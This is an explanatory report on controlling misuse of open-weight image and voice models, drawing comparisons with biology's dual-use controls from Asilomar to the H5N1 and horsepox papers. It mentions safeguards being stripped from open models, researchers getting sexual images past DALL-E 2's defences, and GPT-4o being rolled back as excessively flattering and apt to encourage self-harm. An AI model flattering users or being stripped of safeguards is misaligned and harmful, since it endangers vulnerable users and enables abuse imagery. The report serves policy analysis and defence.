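# What the spread of open image and voice models shows about controlling later dangerous capabilities

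## What open release means and where misuse can be limited

A generative model is a program that produces new images, sound, video or text after training on a large collection of examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output resembles the examples. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in a file that anyone can copy. Since 2022, several companies have put such files online for models that make convincing photographs, voices and video clips. People use these models for art, graphics and amusement, but some also use them to make sexual pictures of classmates and children, or to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money.

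A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, run them privately and modify them. A closed model stays under its owner's control, and people can use it only through the owner's app, website or programming interface. Companies often call open-weight releases "open source", which overstates their openness because most companies keep the training data and code private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of researchers, lists seven levels of access, including intermediate ones such as services that let a customer adapt a model without holding its weights.

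Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset, costs far less than training one from scratch. The result is called a derivative, and its maker can share it too. Many derivatives of image models are low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. An adapter can enable a model to reproduce a painting style or a particular person's face.

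### Why a downloaded copy is out of its maker's hands

Users can run an open model on their own computers without contacting the developer, so the developer sees neither the requests nor the results. No other company is involved that could monitor them. Some oversight is possible when people rent computing power instead, because companies that run models for customers know which models they are running. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could arrange monitoring with these companies.

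Recalling an open-weight model is harder still. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. People download the model more than three million times a month, and every copy keeps working whatever the company decides.

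A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but it helps only where people choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who wants the fault has no reason to install the correction. Filters supplied as separate software with the weights have the same weakness, because whoever runs the model can leave them off. Licence terms restrain only people who obey them or whom the developer can find and sue. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged military use in China of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

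The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removing models from websites as a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may never find another copy, though determined misusers often do. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied sexual deepfakes on a large anonymous forum and traced the models that members recommended to each other. Nearly all the sexual models were available through a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Because the archive is for deleted models, this figure does not measure what share of all removed models survives, but it does show that removal at the source often fails to end access.

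The owner of a closed model has more ways to limit misuse. It can ask customers who they are, refuse requests, inspect outputs, keep logs, suspend accounts and change the model for everyone at once, but it may choose not to. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its image-editing feature to undress people in photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak.

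### The harms, and what to measure them against

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Much AI-generated NCII comes from nudification services, which are apps or websites that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated images and videos. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

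Biologists faced a related problem decades earlier with what they called dual-use research, which is done for legitimate ends but has results that could also help someone cause serious harm. In both fields, the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge are largely the same. For example, an image model that renders the human body well is useful to both illustrators and abusers.

The risk of releasing an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm the release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before 2022, so the existence of abuse does not by itself count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of what open models add,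 asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues used non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an example. Before the current generation of models, one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models also let people fine-tune for a specific person and share the result with others who have no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models that run on a phone or laptop, but cracking down on derivatives tailored for abuse seemed to them feasible and warranted. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but that judgment covered the models of February 2024 and needs to be redone as models improve.

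How much risk a new open image model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with Photoshop and almost nothing compared with last year's open model. If every developer uses last year's model as the baseline, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem but doesn't offer a solution.

### The supply chain and its control points

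Several parties usually handle an open model before anyone misuses it. Kamachee and colleagues describe the stages for video deepfakes and give a rough number of actors at each, and the same order fits images. A control point is a stage between a capability's creation and its misuse where a few identifiable actors can refuse, check or delay.

| Stage | Rough number of actors | Control point | Who can act there |
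|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tens | Training data; release decision | The company that trains the model |
| Model-sharing site | Tens | Hosting; payment | The site; card companies and payment processors |
| Modifier | Thousands | Hosting of derivatives | The site, when a modifier uploads |
| Application | Hundreds | The app itself; payment | App operators, app stores, web hosts, payment processors |
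| User | Millions | Criminal law | Police, prosecutors and courts |

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host both original models and modified versions. Users download a model, alter it and upload the result for others to alter again. The images made with these models then spread through social networks and forums, where removing an image can limit its spread only after it has been made.

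Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model-sharing sites the bottlenecks because it is practical to negotiate with a few dozen companies, while supervising millions of private computers would be hopeless. Misuse also takes less skill further down the chain. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a model developer's, and observe that these groups help each other. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then need only download it.

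Training-data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, is the earliest safeguard. A user who wants an ability the model never acquired has to teach it from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That research concerned language models, and the benefit may not carry over to every kind of content. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Nudity could well be closer to these simpler tendencies, because anyone who wants to restore it can find millions of training pictures online.

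When deciding how to release a model, a developer can keep it closed, open it in stages or offer managed access, which is limited to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access through its own service, and finally it released the weights. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models and found no mention of a staged release in any developer's technical report.

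Later control points depend on the user needing an intermediary. Sites and apps that charge money need payment companies, which put pressure on Civitai before it banned models of real people in 2025. A person who generates images at home for free needs neither a payment company nor an app store, so only criminal law applies, usually after the harm. Biology has one late control point that images lack, because an attacker may have to buy custom DNA from a company that can check the order.

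### Three meanings of "limiting misuse"

Saying that a measure limited misuse can mean that fewer incidents happened, that misuse became more expensive or difficult, or that it was delayed, and a measure can succeed in one of these senses but fail in another.

A fall in incidents is the outcome victims care about, and it is the hardest to measure. The main American clearing house for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. But these totals depend on what companies notice and report, and they include material such as grooming guides as well as images.

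Friction is any added expense, skill requirement, time or risk that deters some misusers but not all. Much of Kamachee and colleagues' case for action by companies depends on it. How far friction reduces incidents depends on how misusers organise. On the forum that Cui and colleagues watched for 41 days, most people asking for fake nudes could not make them, and a small group of volunteers made them instead; the busiest posted 780 items. A barrier that stops nine people in ten prevents little abuse if the tenth takes requests from the others, though it prevents a good deal more where abusers work alone or where asking a stranger feels too risky.

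*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, though the gap varies by capability. A single developer that withholds its weights might therefore delay the release of a comparable open model by a year at most. A few months' delay spares the people whom abusers would have targeted in those months, but it protects people afterwards only if legislators, websites or schools use the time to prepare.

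### Evidence from comparisons

Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 if the open models had been withheld, so the evidence comes from comparing actual cases. Each kind of comparison can mislead in its own ways.

Stable Diffusion 2, an image model whose developer filtered adult content out of the training data, attracted far less sexual use than Stable Diffusion 1. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or its users' preferences may explain part of the gap. An unpopular model also has few derivatives of any kind, so the share that are sexual is more informative than the number. People who avoided the filtered model could keep using the older one, so overall misuse may not have fallen.

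Closed and open models are also hard to compare because they rarely differ only in openness. OpenAI kept its 2022 image model DALL-E 2 closed, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of specific people. But OpenAI also filtered the training images, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked outputs and required users to register. Comparing DALL-E 2 with the open model Stable Diffusion therefore shows the combined effect of keeping the model closed and adding these safeguards.

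Open and closed models also differ in what outsiders can see. Outsiders can count derivatives on a public site, but private use of an open model leaves no public trace, and a closed service's logs belong to its owner. Findings can also depend heavily on which sites researchers study. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the deepfakes on the forum they studied showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. They see a real shift towards ordinary victims, which is plausible because one photograph is now enough to make a deepfake. Some of the gap surely comes from the choice of site, since an earlier, much-studied marketplace accepted only celebrities as targets.

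Researchers can compare activity before and after a ban, a new law or a site closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and a week later one of the largest sexual deepfake sites shut down. The researchers tracked deepfake sections on three other sites. They estimated what would have happened without these events using a "synthetic control" for each section, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed the same path beforehand. Deepfake activity then rose above the estimate on all three sites, by an average of 737 posts a week on one of them.

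That is better evidence than a simple count, but it has weaknesses. On the site with those 737 extra posts, the rise began in mid-March, before the vote. Users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to a British compliance deadline of 16 March. Another site was offline for eleven days in April. On a third, users chose their own labels, so a change in labelling could look like a change in content.

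Displacement matters most for interpreting the result. Misuse fell to zero at the site that closed but rose at its neighbours, so estimating the net effect requires counts from both, and the synthetic controls cover only the neighbours. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the three sites were taking material down. Their result therefore concerns the passage of a law and the loss of one large site, and does not establish what sustained enforcement would do.

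## How biology tried to control dangerous knowledge and materials, 1974 to 2018

Biologists had argued about how to control dangerous research for almost fifty years before anyone could download a capable image model. They tried voluntary pauses, reviews of papers before publication, limits on funding, and licences for dangerous organisms and equipment. People can copy the information in a paper as freely as a file of model weights, but the licences mostly covered physical things that someone has to grow, buy or steal.

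### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford University, was working on a way to carry DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Nobody knew whether such organisms could make people ill if they escaped. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the researchers were biochemists with less experience of biological risks than microbiologists. Researchers at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public, and in 1974 Berg and other leading figures published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, the signatories agreed to a voluntary moratorium on further experiments.

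The moratorium was to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. About 140 biologists and other professionals attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that every experiment should include containment that matched its estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then wrote guidelines for every institution that took federal money for recombinant DNA work. The guidelines banned some experiments outright. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists' early action with sparing them restrictive legislation. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg later wrote that researchers had feared such legislation.

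The pause held, probably because the field was so small. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, their leaders met at the same conferences, and most relied on public grants. A scientist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. The biotechnology industry hardly existed; Genentech, its first big company, was founded in 1976. Scientists also knew that the pause would end with a meeting, which took place about seven months later. European biologists were organised too, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

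Some scientists objected to precautions. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that they would mean fewer grants and slower cancer research, and that researchers should accept some risk. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him at length.

Asilomar dealt with accidents, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, took effect a month later, on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty has never had inspectors. Neither arrangement gave anyone a way to handle a legitimate result that a stranger might read and misuse.

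### The first hard publication cases, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. They had altered the virus while looking for a way to control pest mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?* counts their paper among those that became notorious for the balance of risk and benefit they posed. The scientists and the *Journal of Virology* decided to publish it in full. The United States did not yet have a board to advise on such papers, and most of the debate began after publication.

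A year later Eckard Wimmer's group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had built live poliovirus using the published genome and DNA bought from a commercial supplier. *Science* published the work, again in full. Members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal, but it had no effect on the paper. The result showed that a laboratory could now obtain a virus without getting a sample from anyone, which made locking up samples a less reliable way to control dangerous viruses.

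The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made biological terrorism a political priority. In February 2003 the editors of leading journals said they would change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, appointed a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, known as the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close review, such as making a vaccine ineffective. The committee favored self-government by scientists over compulsory controls and called for a national advisory board.

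The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and swore in 23 members in June 2005. Within months the board had its first case, two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. Scientists had worked out the virus's genetic sequence and recreated it in a laboratory. The NSABB unanimously recommended full publication, and the journals published both papers in full. Paul Keim, who later became the board's acting chair, has said he regrets that it had so little time, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

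The government restricted the virus itself by putting the reconstructed 1918 strain on its list of controlled organisms. Anyone may read the sequence, but only registered laboratories may hold the virus. This arrangement could fail if someone built the virus from its sequence, as researchers had already done with poliovirus.

In 2007 the NSABB proposed that institutions review risky projects before they produced a paper. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records that the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011. Scientists had resisted new procedures, and the government had not pressed them to accept any.

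### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had killed about 60% of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it by 2012. Nearly all of them caught it from birds, but health officials feared a version that would spread between people. In 2006 an NIH panel made it a priority to learn whether the virus could evolve to do this. NIH then funded Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The panel closely examined laboratory safety, but one member, the virologist Robert Webster, told *Nature* in an article reprinted by *Scientific American* that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

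By 2011 both men had made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. His team submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. The first NSABB members received copies on 12 October. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, announced the recommendation on 20 December.

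The board had never before advised withholding anything. Arturo Casadevall, a member who disliked redaction on principle, came to support it because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Keim later told senators that members had unanimously opposed full publication but split over whether to allow a redacted version (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

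The advice had no legal force, as Epstein (2025) stresses in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals held the papers back voluntarily. On 20 January 2012 the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues also stopped this line of research for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. Flu researchers, like the gene-splicing researchers of 1974, were few and knew each other.

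### Why nobody could build a channel for vetted scientists

Redaction depended on managed access. The government promised to give the missing details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them, especially in countries where H5N1 was circulating, but the plan failed before anyone received the details.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to read both versions of the papers under guard. According to the meeting's report, which appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they could not settle who would decide on access, by what criteria, how to send the details safely, or how to keep them secret once dozens of laboratories had them. They also doubted that redaction would conceal much, because the methods were in common use and a knowledgeable scientist could work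 out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the information, but thought the world might need a system for restricted access in future. Most of those present were academic flu researchers, who had an obvious interest in open publication.

NIH's director, Francis Collins, also gave the NSABB legal reasons. Export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to arrange selective release quickly. Withholding data might also wreck a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples in return for benefits such as vaccines. To officials in Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined farmers, redaction looked like the United States keeping the results to itself.

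American policy also had no middle category. A 1985 presidential directive requires agencies to either leave basic research unrestricted or classify it. Tu argues that a middle way would have given false security, since hundreds of scientists would have qualified for the details. He also asks whether such a system would have kept the latest anthrax research from Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. This is a fair objection to treating vetting as a complete defence, but a weaker one to using it to make access harder, because a system open to hundreds of named people still excludes nearly everyone else.

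### The reversal and the dissent

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had by then ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between full publication and none. They backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously. They backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, subject to scientific clarifications.

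The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They had learned that ferrets infected through the air did not die, a point many people had misunderstood, and that the data might help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority concluded the opposite about Fouchier's paper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted no, said he had seen no data that convinced him the altered virus was less virulent than its natural parent. He also complained that he had too little time to assess new findings that had not been peer reviewed.

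Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota and another of the six, criticized the meeting in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his complaint that officials had invited flu researchers with a stake in the result but nobody from front-line disease control, who could have tested the claim that the data would help. He also called the classified security briefing incomplete and useless. Fouchier had told the meeting about another result that was not in the paper, so Osterholm thought the board had only postponed the same decision until the next manuscript. NIH denied that it had designed the agenda to produce a particular outcome.

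Keim told the Senate committee that he agreed the witness list was biased, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for the bias, and they had questioned Fouchier for two hours. He was less comfortable with the briefing, in which intelligence officials had told the board that publication would add little risk and that refusing it would do serious political damage. The members could not check either claim, and Keim believed the briefing greatly affected their votes.

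The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the papers were safe to print. Keim and several colleagues still preferred publication with controlled access, but by March nobody was offering it. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist, thought the work should never have been funded. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the decision was a practical one because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

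### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. The Netherlands treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export under an EU regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In mid-April he said he would submit the paper without a licence. Doing so could have brought six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, and he soon applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it on 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

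*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the seven-week gap to the licence. The licence can explain only part of the gap, because the NSABB had also asked Fouchier for changes and he received the licence eight weeks before his paper was published. The dispute delayed the two papers by roughly half a year.

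Erasmus Medical Center sued to establish that scientists need no licence to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had nothing to appeal. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen points out that the judges never settled whether the work was basic research, which the EU rules exempt. Of all the bodies that had examined the papers, only the Dutch government had used a legal power that could have stopped publication, and it granted the licence.

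### Botulinum, the funding pause and horsepox

In 2013 public-health scientists in California reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. After consulting government agencies, they and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the genetic sequence. Further tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. Withholding the sequence was far easier than withholding the H5N1 research because a single laboratory had found the strain, no treaty depended on sharing it, and it was clear to everyone what would justify release.

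The US government had meanwhile shifted its attention from papers to grants. On 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting, it issued a policy requiring agencies to review any research they fund that involves one of 15 dangerous organisms and toxins and might have one of seven worrying effects. One NIH institute checked 381 outside grants and contracts and found ten that needed further attention, seven of them on influenza. Ebright welcomed the policy but thought it a big weakness that nobody independent would check the agencies' judgments.

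Accidents led to a stronger measure. In 2014 American government laboratories reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, contaminating a mild flu strain with H5N1, and finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed decades earlier. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

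Scientists disagreed. The Cambridge Working Group wanted such work curtailed until someone had measured its risks objectively. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do it safely and that nobody can accurately predict the benefits of research. After two public symposia, a contractor's risk study and an NSABB report, the health department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review above the level of the funding agency. To pass, a project had to concern a pathogen that might credibly cause a pandemic anyway, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question.

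Unlike a review of a finished paper, a funding rule can stop an experiment before there is a result to leak, but only if someone identifies the experiment. Epstein reports that only four proposals went through the new review up to 2024. Two were approved with changes, one received money only for its safer parts, and one failed. In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the review. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the work, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

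The horsepox case fell outside these rules because the virus was not on the American list of 15 and no federal grant was involved. David Evans's group at the University of Alberta in Canada built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought from a company. A private American firm that hoped to develop a vaccine paid for the work. The journal *PLOS ONE* had its own committee review the paper for possible misuse, decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and published it in January 2018. Critics replied that the world already had smallpox vaccines and that the paper made it easier to rebuild smallpox. So authors and a journal made the last big publication decision of the period, as had happened with mousepox in 2001.

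### Controls on organisms and equipment

American controls on dangerous biological materials grew out of a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, a man with links to white supremacists, ordered the bacteria from a commercial collection using the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law on shipments of "select agents", listed organisms and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops.

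After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the rules from shipping to possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set criminal penalties for unauthorised possession, and a 2002 law required laboratories to register and their staff to pass background checks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture inspects the laboratories. These rules also covered the bird flu work.

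The main instrument for controlling exports across borders is the Australia Group, an informal group of governments formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, organisms, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters, and each member requires an export licence for the listed items under its own law. The lists also cover some technical knowledge, with exemptions for basic research and information in the public domain. The EU wrote the lists into the regulation that the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's paper, although the system was built mainly for goods.

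### Did material controls work better?

Governments could enforce controls on materials better than controls on knowledge. A laboratory that keeps anthrax without registering commits a crime, but an author who ignored the NSABB's advice broke no law. An organism also remains unavailable as long as it stays in a locked freezer, while a paper that gets out once stays available. Journals published every disputed paper described here, and the details they withheld from the botulinum papers came out later. The select-agent rules closed a route that someone had used, which is direct evidence that they made dangerous organisms harder to obtain.

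The rules have large gaps, though. Many of the organisms occur in nature: anthrax lives in soil, and H5N1 was infecting poultry in several countries. Many governments also had few rules. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that very few of the 87 countries in one survey had even defined a select agent in law, and that their export controls were no better. The rules also don't stop insiders. If the FBI was right about Ivins, who died before any trial, the deadliest biological attack in American history was carried out by a man whose job gave him access to anthrax. The forgotten smallpox vials, too, stayed in a government laboratory the whole time the law was being tightened.

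It is much harder to say whether the controls prevented attacks, because so few people have attempted any. A religious commune in Oregon poisoned salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made 751 people ill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993 but hurt nobody because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed, apparently for lack of skill. Both groups acted before the American rules of 1996, when biological attacks were already rare.

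A few failed attempts could not rule out that most attempts would succeed. Suppose three groups had made serious attempts under the current rules and all had failed. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The same reasoning applies to publication. Nobody is publicly known to have used the mousepox, poliovirus, 1918 or H5N1 papers in an attack. If the absence of attacks proved that material controls worked, it would equally prove that full publication did no harm, and most people who make the first argument would reject the second. The case for material controls has to rest on their visible effects. They make organisms harder to get and subject the people who hold them to inspection. By that measure they did better than publication review, which mostly delayed papers by a few months.

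Controls on physical materials were losing their advantage by 2018. Researchers synthesized poliovirus (reported in 2002) and horsepox (reported in 2018) starting with DNA ordered from a company, and securing stored virus samples does not prevent such an order. Only the seller can refuse it, by checking orders for dangerous sequences, a practice called synthesis screening.

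## Image models from face-swapping to Stable Diffusion, 2017 to 2022

Developers can limit what people do with image generators only through the training data, the weights or the service built around the weights. There is no physical material to control, as there is in biology, where labs can lock up pathogen samples and DNA suppliers can refuse orders. Between 2017 and 2022 some developers used these controls and others did not, and comparing the results gives some of the best evidence on how well each one works.

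### Face-swapping code and DeepNude

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its account of AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping model. Such a model trains on many pictures of one person's face, then puts that face onto someone else's body in an existing photo or video. Independent programmers wrote the early tools and published the code, so no company could withdraw them. The tools took skill to run, and the results were uneven. Celebrities were the easiest targets because many photographs of them were already online.

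DeepNude, a program that appeared in 2019, could produce a fake nude image of a woman from only a photograph of her clothed. Ding and colleagues put its active users at more than 95,000. Its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, so it could not produce nude images of men, an early sign of how closely a model's abilities follow its training data. The developer withdrew it that June, within days of a news report on the program.

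People who had downloaded DeepNude kept their copies, and some put code for it online. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, which found DeepNude repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, four years after the withdrawal. Casual use probably fell once people could no longer get the program from its maker, but nobody seems to have measured it.

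### GPT-2 and the first attempt to hold back

In 2019, OpenAI made the first prominent attempt to hold back a generative model, a text model called GPT-2. It could continue a passage in fairly fluent English, which raised worries about automated spam and disinformation. OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months, smallest first (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Between releases, the company's staff and outside partners studied how people might misuse it.

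OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during those nine months, according to Kapoor and colleagues. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case the delay protected nobody. People may also have misused it without OpenAI noticing, since a machine-written spam message looks much like any other. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether staged release prevents harm. It does show that a company can withhold the larger versions of a model for months, though in 2019 few others could have published a rival.

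The GPT-2 episode changed release habits more than it resolved any questions. Solaiman surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers usually released models openly before GPT-2, while large companies mostly kept their strongest models closed afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025.

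### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The image generators of 2022 were mostly diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Training starts with a large collection of captioned images. At each step the training program takes an image, mixes in random noise, and adjusts the network so that it better estimates the noise from the spoiled image and the caption. If x is the image, ε the noise and t the degree of mixing, the spoiled image is

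x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε,

where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as t rises. The network produces an estimate of ε from x_t, t and the caption, and training reduces the average squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network uses the user's description to estimate what part of it is noise. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process, usually a few dozen times. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write this as x = M(p, z), where the model M turns a description p and starting noise z into an image x. The same description with different starting noise gives a different image.

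Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder turns the description into numbers, a denoising network does the work described above, and an autoencoder translates between ordinary images and a compressed form. According to the model card that Microsoft hosts for a later version, the autoencoder reduces height and width by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each point instead of three colour values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4). The denoising network therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers, which is a large part of why the model runs on a home computer.

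To estimate the noise, the network in effect predicts what pictures with such a caption usually look like. If the training data included no pictures of a certain kind of thing, the network has little to base that prediction on. The training data therefore largely determines what a model can depict, which is why DeepNude failed on pictures of men.

These models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on both images of children and adult sexual images may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data held none. Creţu and colleagues conclude that, besides removing CSAM from the data, a developer must also remove images of children, adult sexual images, or both. They describe an earlier model whose developers had removed every picture of a person from the training data. Nobody could get it to produce people afterwards. This prevents sexual images, at least until someone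 retrains the model, but few customers want an image generator that cannot draw a person.

### DALL-E 2 and the delay that closure bought

OpenAI showed the first DALL-E in January 2021 and kept it closed. Its images were only 256 by 256 pixels. By July, an engineer named Boris Dayma had built an open imitation, DALL-E Mini, for a Google and Hugging Face competition, according to Inverse. Its pictures were crude. Making realistic fakes of real people with tools from before 2022 took skill, patience and some luck.

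DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April 2022, could turn a sentence into a near-photographic image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At first only a few thousand people could use it. Hany Farid, an image-forensics researcher who was one of them, recalls in Discover's *Text-To-Image AI* that OpenAI's rules forbade nudity, hate, violence and identifiable people. On 20 July the company moved to a paid beta with many more users. According to Michigan Public (2022), users saw a warning that they could lose their accounts if they repeatedly tried to break the rules. Kamachee and colleagues report that researchers later got some sexual images past DALL-E 2's defences. Google gave outsiders no access to its comparable model, Imagen.

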